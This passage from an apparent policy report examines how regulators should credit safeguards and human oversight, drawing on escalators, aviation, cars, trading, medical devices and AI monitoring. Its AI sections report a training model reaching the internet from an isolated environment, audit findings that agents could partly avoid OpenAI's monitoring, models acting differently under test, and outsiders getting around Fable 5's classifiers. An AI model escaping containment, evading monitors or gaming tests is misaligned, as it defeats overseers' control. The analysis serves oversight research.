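The four grades record whether a stop was available, but not why people left it unused. One reason is that the person who sees the danger often lacks the authority to act on it. In American chemical plants, federal rules assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators, while an employee who notices a hazard has only the right to refuse dangerous work. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. A benefits office could adopt the same rule for a clerk who notices its software refusing strange claims.

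People do not always use a safety mechanism, even when they have the authority to. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which any of them was allowed to use. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Publicity about the death may have helped as much as the campaign, but either way people used the same button sooner once they had it in mind.

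Stopping also has drawbacks, which often fall on the person who stops. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and go around if their approach is unstable, but they do so only about 3% of the time, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. Going around takes time and fuel, and a pilot who continues will usually land safely. Each safe landing may then make the next unstable approach seem more acceptable.

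Office work can create a similar incentive. Suppose a reviewer has a target of 60 cases an hour, and each override requires a written explanation that takes ten minutes. Every override puts the reviewer ten cases behind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding should not harm the careers of reviewers who work under such targets. An office could do this by excluding the time spent on overrides when it calculates a reviewer's hourly rate.

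### How much people trust the system

Some reviewers don't intervene because they trust the machine. Researchers call this automation bias, which includes following wrong advice and failing to act because the machine gave no warning.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how advice from an AI system affected medical experts' estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. The experts made their estimates first on their own and then with the advice, and some of the assessments had time limits. The researchers looked at whether the advice moved an expert's estimate across a 25% threshold.

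In 67 of 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts changed their judgment to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in the other 38. The reported automation bias rate was therefore about 7% (38 out of 560). Time pressure did not change that rate, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

The 7% figure understates how often experts gave way to bad advice, because the AI was right in many of the 560 assessments. The balance of 38 harmful changes to 29 helpful ones also depends on how often the AI was wrong. With a more accurate system, the same experts would have fewer chances to be misled.

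People can also trust a system too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets from the US military academy at West Point and members of the public identified aircraft with the help of an algorithm. They followed incorrect advice between 4% and 9% of the time, depending on the group, but both groups failed to follow correct advice about 45% of the time. An overseer with that tendency might often stop a system that was working properly, which could persuade managers to remove the stop button.

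Laboratory studies may exaggerate over-reliance among professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that matched their own work. Similar studies did find bias, but their evidence was much weaker.

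### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight and argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk-scoring software, but usually for the worse, by detaining people it recommended releasing. Green also cites studies in which explanations of an algorithm's output led people to trust it more even when it was wrong.

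Green concludes that oversight rules can do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. His main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of warnings and relied on judges' discretion. Green replies that if the software wasn't good enough to use without a judge's oversight, there was little evidence that a judge would make it good enough. The rule also allows the agency to blame a bad decision on the official who approved it, even if that official had no say in buying or designing the software.

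The best evidence against Green comes from the courts. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes the first randomised field trial of a risk-scoring tool, which covered 1,891 cases and found no effect on the main outcomes. The review reports no sign in existing research that judges rely on such tools too much, though it calls for longer studies. This is evidence against the fear that judges will simply obey the software, but it does not show that they catch its errors, since the trial would also have found no effect if judges had ignored every score.

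Others reply that oversight fails when organisations design it badly. Manheim and Homewood think a person can control an automated process effectively if its designers plan for this and can explain why it works. Green himself mentions a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

The two sides are closer than they first appear, because Green still wants algorithms to be supervised. He proposes that agencies justify each system in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. This would be slow for minor tools, and the best evidence may not exist until staff have tried the system. But his demand for evidence is reasonable whenever an agency wants credit for having a human reviewer. His criticism is mainly about people judging one decision at a time. It applies less to a manager who pauses a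 system after fifty complaints, because the manager has far more evidence than a clerk looking at a single score.

### Ignored alarms and partial coverage

People's attention fades when they watch a process that rarely requires them to act, so companies add alarms. But staff may explain an alarm away, as OpenAI's on-call team did in June 2026 when it let a test continue. They may also receive more alarms than they can investigate.

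OpenAI now filters its alerts in stages. Classifiers that need little compute first check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. AI reviewers then examine what the classifiers flag, and only the more serious cases reach a person. The reviewers also examine a random 5% of the unflagged activity, which makes it possible to estimate how much the classifiers miss. If the reviewers found ten problems in that sample, for example, the classifiers would have missed about 200 in all, not counting problems that the reviewers cannot recognise either.

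OpenAI used its safeguards in September 2026, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions, on its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.

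Monitors can't detect misbehaviour in activity they don't cover. The Hugging Face intrusion began in tests for which OpenAI had not turned on its misbehaviour monitors. METR found that OpenAI's internal monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning runs when outside testing began on 21 July 2026. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, carried out that testing over three weeks. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. They also found that agents could, in principle, have avoided some of the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the testers have not verified this,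 according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

Gaps in monitoring are easy to overlook because unmonitored activity produces no alarms. A manager who sees no alarms on the screen may assume all is well when part of the system isn't connected to it.

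### The T.J. Hooper

A company might defend a gap in its safeguards by pointing out that its competitors have the same gap. A US federal appeals court rejected a similar defence in the 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper*.

In March 1928 the *Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges up the east coast when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs had taken shelter. Both tugs had radios, but these belonged to the captains, the tugs' owner had not checked them, and they were out of order.

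Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable despite its argument that radios were not yet standard equipment. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to what is prudent, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must decide what prudence requires.

The decision doesn't oblige every company to adopt every new safeguard. Hand noted that a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable if somebody maintained it, and that some tugs already had one. There was therefore no settled custom against radios, and his broader statement went further than the case required. The same reasoning would apply strongly to a company that let ten agents share one bank key to save a few minutes' work, but only weakly to one that had not adopted an expensive and unproven tool for finding hidden objectives in a model.

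The broken radios matter as much as the missing ones. The tugs carried radios as a safety device, but nobody was responsible for keeping them working, and the court gave the owner no credit for them.

### Records that show use

A regulator that wants to know whether a company uses a safeguard can ask for six kinds of record. Each can mislead if the regulator reads it without the others.

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead | What to request with it |
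|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of activity the safeguard applies to | The remaining share may be the most dangerous | A list of exclusions, with reasons |
| Activation logs | When people used the safeguard, and what happened next | An empty log may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody noticed | Complaints and faults that came to light in other ways |
| Drill results | Whether staff can use the safeguard | Stopping in a drill costs nobody any business | What happened to staff who made real stops |
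| Response times | How quickly staff react | An average can hide the worst delays | The slowest cases, timed from the start of the fault |
| Override rates | How often reviewers disagree with the system | A low rate may mean a good system or an inattentive reviewer | The share of overrides that were right, and the errors reviewers missed |
| Staffing | Who was on duty | People on the rota may lack time or authority | Cases per reviewer, and access rights |

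Coverage figures need a clear definition. The estimate of 75% to 94% for OpenAI was the share of traffic *eligible* for monitoring, which is not necessarily the share examined closely. A percentage of traffic also gives every action equal weight, so a company could monitor 99% of its agents' actions and leave out the 1% that move money.

An activation log does not record the times when somebody should have used a safety mechanism but didn't. For the escalator near Boston, a log would show a successful stop at 5:21 in the morning, but not the twenty minutes in which nobody pressed the button. Comparing the log with camera footage, complaints or repair records can reveal such gaps.

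The choice of average matters when reporting response times. If staff answer nine alerts in two minutes each and the tenth in ten hours, the median is two minutes and the mean is about an hour. A reader couldn't tell from either figure that one fault went unanswered for ten hours.

Staffing figures are more useful when the regulator uses them to calculate how much time reviewers have for each case. If two reviewers at a benefits office check 1,600 refusals a day between them, and each works seven hours without a break, they have about 32 seconds per refusal. The office can truthfully say that a person reviews every case, even though the reviewers can't be reading many of the files.

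Override rates are easy to misread. When software makes yes-or-no recommendations, overriding a wrong one corrects an error, but overriding a right one creates an error.

| Office | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Overrides that were right | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewer | 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Poor software, inattentive reviewer | 100 | 10 | 9 | 92 |
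| Poor software, reviewer who overrides at random | 100 | 100 | 10 | 180 |

The first two offices both have an override rate of 1%, but one has 46 times as many errors as the other. The third has a rate of 10% and might look the most diligent, but its reviewer makes the results worse than they would be with no review. Green describes official guidance that treats decisions as fully automated if people agree with the software too often. The third office would easily pass such a test, and a minimum override rate would encourage other offices to review decisions the way it does.

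A better test is to give reviewers cases with known answers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases in which the system is known to be wrong, and an office could mix similar cases into ordinary work. A low override rate on real cases is reassuring if the reviewer catches 45 of 50 planted errors, but not if the reviewer catches only five. The planted cases have to look ordinary, and the office must remove them before they affect a real claimant. It should also plant some unusual-looking cases in which the software is right, so that a reviewer can't pass by rejecting everything odd.

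## How car, trading and medical-device regulators credit a safeguard

Engineers and regulators in other fields had to decide how far to trust a human overseer or a stop button long before AI agents existed. Carmakers grade how well drivers can cope with a fault. EU trading rules require firms to be able to cancel their orders immediately, and medical-device makers must check every safeguard in two separate ways.

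### Controllability classes in cars

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, rates each hazard on severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often a car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability reflects how many drivers, or other people on the road, could usually avoid the harm.

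| Class | Meaning | Share who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more |
| C3 | Difficult or impossible to control | Less than 90% |

Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously the maker must design and test the system. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the three ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, or if any rating is zero, ordinary quality control is enough.

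Suppose a fault in a steering assistant could pull a car towards the next lane at motorway speed. The severity is S3 and the exposure E4. If few drivers could hold the car straight, controllability is C3 and the level is D. If tests supported C2, the level would fall to C, and if they supported C1, to B. Each step up in controllability therefore lowers the required rigour by one level, which is close to the kind of credit the European Parliament wanted in the AI Act.

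The standard avoids the AI Act's circularity, though, because engineers must rate the hazard as if the system had no internal safety mechanisms. A limiter inside the steering assistant that would stop the pull cannot lower the level, because the level determines how carefully the maker must build that limiter. The driver's ability to hold the wheel can count because it is outside the system.

The ratings are partly guesswork. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* warns that engineers have to make many assumptions even with the standard's examples. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) identifies controllability as the critical factor, and finds it unclear how a maker should build the evidence for the class it chooses. That evidence matters because a maker has less work to do if it rates drivers' ability to control the car generously.

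### A test with twenty drivers

The *Code of Practice ADAS* (2009), a European guide to developing driver assistance systems, lists three routes to a final proof of controllability. The first two are a panel of experts from several disciplines and a sign-off by the developers. The third is a test with "naive subjects", ordinary drivers who don't know what is about to happen, and it is the only one that produces a number an outsider can check.

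In a typical test, 20 drivers experience the fault on a track or in a simulator, and each passes or fails by criteria set beforehand. Under ISO 26262's guidance, 20 passes out of 20 count as evidence of about 85% controllability with 95% confidence. The calculation used for stop mechanisms gives an exact lower bound of 0.05^(1/20), or about 86%.

| Result | Lowest controllability consistent with it, at 95% confidence |
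|---|---|
| 19 of 20 pass | 78% |
| 20 of 20 pass | 86% |
| 29 of 29 pass | 90% |
| 299 of 299 pass | 99% |

A test in which all 20 drivers succeed therefore falls short of the 90% needed for C2, but engineers may use it to support that class, along with their experience of similar systems. To show the 99% needed for C1, they would need all of 299 drivers to succeed, which may not be feasible, according to the guidance. The 99% threshold is therefore far more precise than the evidence companies usually have for it.

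The test is still demanding, since a system that exactly 90% of drivers could control would get a perfect score only 12% of the time. The test's larger weakness is that it measures drivers who are new to the car. After six months without a steering assistant failure, the same drivers may pay less attention to the road and look at their phones.

### The Autopilot inquiry

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating it after Teslas struck emergency vehicles. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the inquiry, excludes 489 of them for reasons such as another driver being at fault or insufficient data. In 211 of the other 467, the front of the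 Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) provides the evidence on attention. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an engaged driver would have been able to see the hazard. The time was at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it was at least ten. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

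These drivers had met Tesla's own criteria for paying attention. The safeguard was installed, switched on and, by those criteria, working. But it checked for a hand on the wheel, and a driver can keep a hand there without looking at the road. A regulator who had asked Tesla for the share of drivers who passed its attention checks would have received a reassuring figure that may have shown little about whether they were watching the road.

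NHTSA concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system was not appropriate for Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities", and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. Because NHTSA judged the engagement system against what Autopilot allowed, the same checks might have been adequate for a feature that invited less trust. Autopilot's steering switched off when drivers tried to adjust it themselves, whereas the rival systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. Investigators also thought the name "Autopilot" led people to expect too much.

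Investigators could not work out from Tesla's data how often cars using Autopilot crashed. The company mostly received data about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags inflate in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. Investigators relied instead on the circumstances of individual crashes. Their findings are good evidence that Autopilot's safeguard repeatedly failed in the same way, but they do not establish whether Autopilot made driving more or less dangerous overall.

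### Whether the recall worked

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars to change their software. The update enlarged the warnings on some models and made the attention checks stricter in certain situations. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings lost access to Autopilot for a week. The update also let drivers turn the whole system on with a single pull of a lever, a change meant to reduce confusion about which functions were active.

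NHTSA closed its inquiry on 25 April 2024 and opened another the same day to find out whether the changes had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, testers covered the cabin camera and could find no difference in the timing of the first warnings before and after the update. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars already sold, and testers found they could change it while driving.

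Twenty crashes do not prove that the remedy failed, since one that halved the number of crashes would still leave some. To judge it, investigators needed to know how far people had driven with and without it. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for:

- the weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update;
- the number of warnings that drivers received each week;
- the number of cars in which the single-pull setting was on;
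- any percentage by which Tesla had predicted that a change would reduce crashes, and how it had calculated this;
- any tests of the changes on human participants.

An AI regulator could send nearly the same list to a company that said it had fixed its oversight. The third item is about use, and most of the others are about effectiveness.

According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, had received the update by January 2026. This figure does not measure whether their drivers watch the road more. NHTSA did not appear to have published a conclusion from its check on the remedy by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it.

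The agency is now asking similar questions about Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software. AP's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) describes nine crashes in which the software failed to alert drivers quickly in fog and other poor conditions. Tesla told regulators that an update would have prevented three of them. NHTSA (2026) plans to examine which cars can receive the update, how well it detects poor visibility, and how it warns the driver.

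NHTSA sometimes closes a case without deciding whether a safeguard works, so a closed investigation is not proof that the safeguard is good. In April 2026 it ended an inquiry into a feature that lets owners move a parked Tesla by phone, because the incidents were rare and minor and Tesla had updated the software. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the agency did not rule out a safety defect. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency ended that inquiry because the demonstrated hazard was low.

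### Cars without a driver to take over

Tesla's new Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so Tesla cannot rely on the occupants to steer or brake when something goes wrong. Under ISO 26262, many faults would therefore be rated C3 unless people outside the car could avoid the harm. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and Tesla put the first Cybercabs into commercial service on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the data behind the certification (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit will consider how far Tesla relied on treating some safety standards as inapplicable to such a car.

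California restricted Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, more narrowly. On 11 November 2026 the state barred the company's driverless cars only from freeways, the setting where they had failed, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reported that month that Waymo knew of no resulting collisions or injuries and that its cars were still running on city streets. Waymo's own analysis found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, but that average does not measure how they behave at a closed freeway.

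NHTSA is also checking a software fix by Waymo. CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon* reports that the agency's inquiry covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and concerns violations around school buses. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix.

### Kill functions in trading

EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", which means it can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges and other venues it is connected to. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that staff can cancel the orders of one faulty algorithm and leave the others running. Compliance staff must have direct access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

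A firm must have a kill function to trade by algorithm at all, so having one does not qualify it for lighter rules. The firm must also review its arrangements every year. Its risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors (if it has any) check the report, and senior managers approve it. The review must include testing the firm's systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months, which is a usefully specific test of whether they can cope with unusually heavy trading. But the regulation doesn't require a timed drill of the kill function, and most of the people who judge the evidence work for the firm.

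The failure of Knight Capital, an American broker, shows how much can go wrong around such a control. On 1 August 2012, Knight started using new software on the system that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician had copied the software to only seven of the eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders set off an old function, unused for years, which kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customer's request. In about 45 minutes, the system made more than four million trades while handling 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

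The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Knight $12 million in 2013 and described several safeguards that had not helped. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares built up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed these as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. During the emergency, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

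The loss averaged about $170,000 a second. If it had built up evenly, a complete stop after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million. The EU regulation, which took effect in 2018, requires alerts within five seconds of the triggering event and automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders. These requirements address part of the problem, but they cannot ensure that staff will stop a system they are still trying to repair, and cancelling unexecuted orders does not reverse completed trades.

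Knight also shows the weakness of self-assessment. A US rule already required brokers like Knight to review their controls every year and their chief executives to certify them. The SEC found that Knight's certificate did not attest that its controls met the rule.

### Two checks on every control in medical devices

Makers of medical devices follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing risk. When they find an unacceptable risk, they must consider three kinds of control in order of preference:

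1. a design that is inherently safe;
2. protective measures in the device or its manufacture;
3. safety information for users and, where appropriate, training.

An infusion pump, for example, can harm a patient if the drug runs freely when a nurse removes the tube. The maker should first look for a design in which this cannot happen. If there is none, the maker can add an automatic clamp or an alarm. A warning label comes last because it depends on somebody reading it. A 2012 European edition of the standard was stricter and told makers not to count information for users as reducing risk at all.

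By this ranking, the larger warnings in Tesla's recall were among the weaker changes, and the one-week suspension was stronger because it did not depend on the driver's cooperation. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the same reasoning with fire safety. Engineers first try to remove the fuel and the sources of ignition, and add a suppression system only if that is impossible or inadequate. The suppression system adds a new hazard, because it can fail. ISO 14971 similarly requires makers to check whether a control creates new risks.

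The standard also requires a maker to verify separately that it has implemented each control and that the control is effective. AI companies often treat these as one question. For the clamp, inspectors might compare the final design with pumps from the production line to check that every pump has one. To show that the clamp works, the maker could ask nurses to remove the tube in a mock ward and measure whether any drug escapes. A clamp could pass the inspection but fail in the ward because nurses routinely prop it open to save time.

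ISO 14971 lets the maker decide how much risk is acceptable, so a company can carry out both checks faithfully against a weak threshold. For riskier devices, an outside body or a public agency normally reviews the file before sale. Neither check shows how hospitals will later use the device, and staff may turn down an alarm that goes off too often. ISO 14971 therefore requires makers to keep collecting information after production and to reopen their assessment if they learn something new.

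### What carries over to general-purpose AI

The two checks from ISO 14971 apply almost unchanged to safeguards outside a model. If a wholesaler says it can cancel its payment agent's bank key, an auditor can confirm that each copy of the agent has its own key, then cancel one and see whether payments stop. The standard's order of preference also applies. An agent without permission to change suppliers' bank details is safer than one that must ask first, and both are safer than one whose users have only read a warning.

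ISO 26262's rule against counting internal safeguards also suits AI. A legislator who wants to credit human control could count only what people outside the system can do, not its built-in filters and monitors. The company would still have to prove that people can do those things. To test this, a benefits office could give 20 reviewers a faulty batch of decisions without telling them what was wrong. If all 20 stopped the system in time, the office could claim only about 86% controllability, and only for that fault and that kind of reviewer.

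The exposure rating is much harder to transfer. A carmaker can estimate how often its customers drive on wet motorways, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything its users will ask for, and somebody may later connect the model to a laboratory or a payroll system. The hazards are equally open-ended, whereas the methods for cars and medical devices begin with a list of hazards. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, states that an AI system must be used only in the environments for which it has been validated. A hospital that uses a model to schedule appointments can follow this rule, but the rule gives the model's developer little help. Controllability ratings therefore make more sense for a particular product than for the underlying model.

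Conventional safety arguments also depend on determinism. The IET explains that engineers traditionally show that the same inputs to a system always produce the same result, and that the system's operation is safe. It finds a gap between the methods used to build AI and those that safety standards recommend, and thinks companies will have to fill it with other kinds of argument. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a range of approaches, from giving the AI component no credit and relying entirely on simpler guards around it to claiming full credit for the AI's own behaviour.

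A language model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a clamp closes just as firmly whether or not it is being inspected. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly only while it lasted. But engineers wrote that behaviour into the software on purpose, while a language model may change its behaviour in a test without anyone having intended it.

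Researchers exposed the Volkswagen problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. A regulator could similarly compare an AI system's test results with logs of its real use. This would work best for behaviour common enough to appear in the logs, such as ignoring a routine request to stop. It would help little with failures that happen once in a million tasks or that the system conceals.

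## How much an available safeguard should count in a decision

A carmaker that shows that most drivers can cope with a fault in a part may design that part to a less demanding standard. An AI regulator that accepts a company's evidence about a safeguard must also decide what the company gets in return.

### Forms of credit

A regulator can give credit in at least five ways:

- **None at classification.** The system stays in its class however good its safeguards are. This avoids the circularity in which a safeguard releases the company from the duty to maintain it.
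- **A rebuttable presumption.** The regulator assumes that strict rules apply unless the provider proves otherwise. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations falls under stricter duties by default, but its provider can argue that its particular characteristics keep it from posing systemic risks.
- **Conditional credit.** The regulator relaxes a restriction for as long as the company keeps supplying fresh evidence or meeting stated conditions.
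- **Lighter duties.** The system keeps its class, but the regulator drops or reduces particular requirements that the safeguard makes less necessary.
- **A lower penalty.** The company gets nothing in advance, but pays less if something goes wrong despite serious precautions.

Under Article 99(7) of the AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, authorities deciding whether to fine a company and how much must consider, where appropriate, its degree of responsibility in light of the technical and organisational measures "implemented by it". This is closer to a test of use than the classification provision, under which the Commission considers the technical solutions "available". A company that bought a monitoring tool and never switched it on has not implemented it. Authorities also consider whether the company reported the violation itself, cooperated, acted negligently and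 tried to reduce the harm.

EU privacy law has a very similar factor, so guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates national privacy regulators, suggests how authorities might apply Article 99(7). In one of its examples, a hospital restricted staff to the patient files of their own department, but staff who changed departments kept access to the old files. At least 150 of the 3,500 staff had improper access, which exposed at least 20,000 files. The EDPB rates this as a violation of medium seriousness, for which the calculation starts at 10% to 20% of the maximum fine. The hospital's other security measures worked, but they did not improve the rating because the law already required them.

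In *Harmonising enforcement in methods to calculate GDPR fines* (2022), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE objected that the draft guidance would give companies credit only for going "above and beyond" their legal obligations. It asked that compliance also count in exceptional cases, and that companies get credit for effective measures they take after an investigation begins, since they may not have known about the problem before. Credit for these later measures is reasonable when they help victims. Credit for compliance is harder to justify, because a routine discount for doing what the law requires would make violations cheaper.

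Article 101 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to also take into account commitments made in codes of practice when it fines developers of general-purpose models. The article does not specify whether a commitment should raise or lower the fine. A sensible reading is that keeping a commitment counts in the developer's favour and breaking it counts against them.

### Coverage, timely use and effectiveness

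To decide how much credit a safeguard deserves, a regulator needs an estimate of how much risk it removes. Adding coverage to the earlier calculation of remaining harm gives a simple model:

share of risk removed = *c* × *u* × *e*.

Coverage, *c*, is the share of expected harm that arises where the safeguard applies. As before, *u* is timely use and *e* is effectiveness, but both are now shares of harm instead of errors.

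Suppose these values are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.99. Out of 1,000 equally harmful errors, the safeguard covers 900, staff use it in time for 450 of those, and it prevents about 446, which removes about 45% of the risk. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

| Improvement | Coverage | Timely use | Effectiveness | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 44.6% |
| Perfect effectiveness | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 45.0% |
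| Full coverage | 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 49.5% |
| More timely use | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 80.2% |

A safeguard that scores 99% in the laboratory could therefore remove anywhere from 0% to 99% of the risk, depending on its coverage and use.

Each value is conditional on the one before it, so a regulator can't simply take the effectiveness figure from laboratory tests. Suppose staff can cancel 99% of payments in tests, but real faults tend to occur when the bank's systems are overloaded, when only 80% of cancellations succeed. The right value for *e* is 0.8, and the safeguard removes 36% of the risk.

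The model also gives the wrong answer if a regulator counts errors without weighing their severity. If 990 errors cost £100 each and 10 cost £100,000 each, a safeguard that catches all the small errors and none of the large ones stops 99% of the errors but prevents only 9% of the loss.

Multiplying the results for several safeguards can also be misleading. Two safeguards that each remove 80% of the risk would together leave 4% if their failures were unrelated. But if both depend on the same alert system, which fails in cases that make up 10% of the risk, and their other failures are unrelated, they would together leave about 11%, even though each still removes 80% on its own.

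The model also assumes that harm doesn't move to wherever the safeguard is weakest. That may be roughly true of accidental errors in a payroll system, but it is a poor assumption about attackers, who may look for the 10% of activity that a safeguard misses and concentrate on it. The model also leaves out the harm a safeguard causes, for example by blocking legitimate work.

### Incentives

If a written procedure costs €5,000 and a year of realistic drills costs €50,000, a company that gets the same credit for either has little reason to pay for the drills. Credit encourages companies to invest in safeguards only if it depends on evidence that is hard to produce without a working safeguard, such as results from unannounced drills and records of real stops.

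Regulators may not insist on such evidence. Seth and Sankarapu, who questioned what behavioural tests can prove about hidden objectives, describe an "incentive gradient" in which pressure to release products quickly, competition between countries and the convenience of simple tests favour evidence about a model's visible behaviour over deeper checks. Once one law accepts that evidence, they expect later laws to copy the standard. They present this as a reason to expect the problem to persist, not as a proven cause.

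Regulators can encourage companies to build better safeguards by relaxing some of their duties. But a regulator that rewards a company for a good override by waiving the duty to log its use would lose the records that show whether staff still use it. Waiving paperwork on a risk that the override has largely removed would be safer.

A lower penalty rewards measures that a company actually took, and investigators can check those measures against a real failure. But the incentive may be small. If a company expects a €1 million fine, a 5% chance of getting caught and a 30% discount for good safeguards, the discount has an expected value of €15,000. That alone would not persuade the company to buy a €100,000 safeguard.

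A regulator can go further and treat the availability of a safeguard as a reason to require it. As the *T.J. Hooper* case showed for ships' radios, such a requirement can spread a good practice that an industry has been slow to adopt. It may also discourage invention. Suppose a developer finds a monitor that catches twice as many dangerous actions but doubles the developer's computing costs. If publishing the discovery would soon oblige the developer to use the monitor everywhere, the developer may keep quiet or stop looking for such tools. A company that sells monitors has the opposite incentive, because a requirement to use them would bring it customers.

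Regulators could reduce the problem by allowing time before a new safeguard becomes compulsory and giving credit to companies that adopt it early. They could also require a result, such as stopping an agent within two minutes, and let companies find cheaper ways to achieve it. How strongly either incentive affects AI developers is unknown.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government had to decide how much a safeguard should count after outsiders found a way around part of it. On 9 June Anthropic had released the same underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers meant to block dangerous requests, so its release depended heavily on trust in those classifiers.

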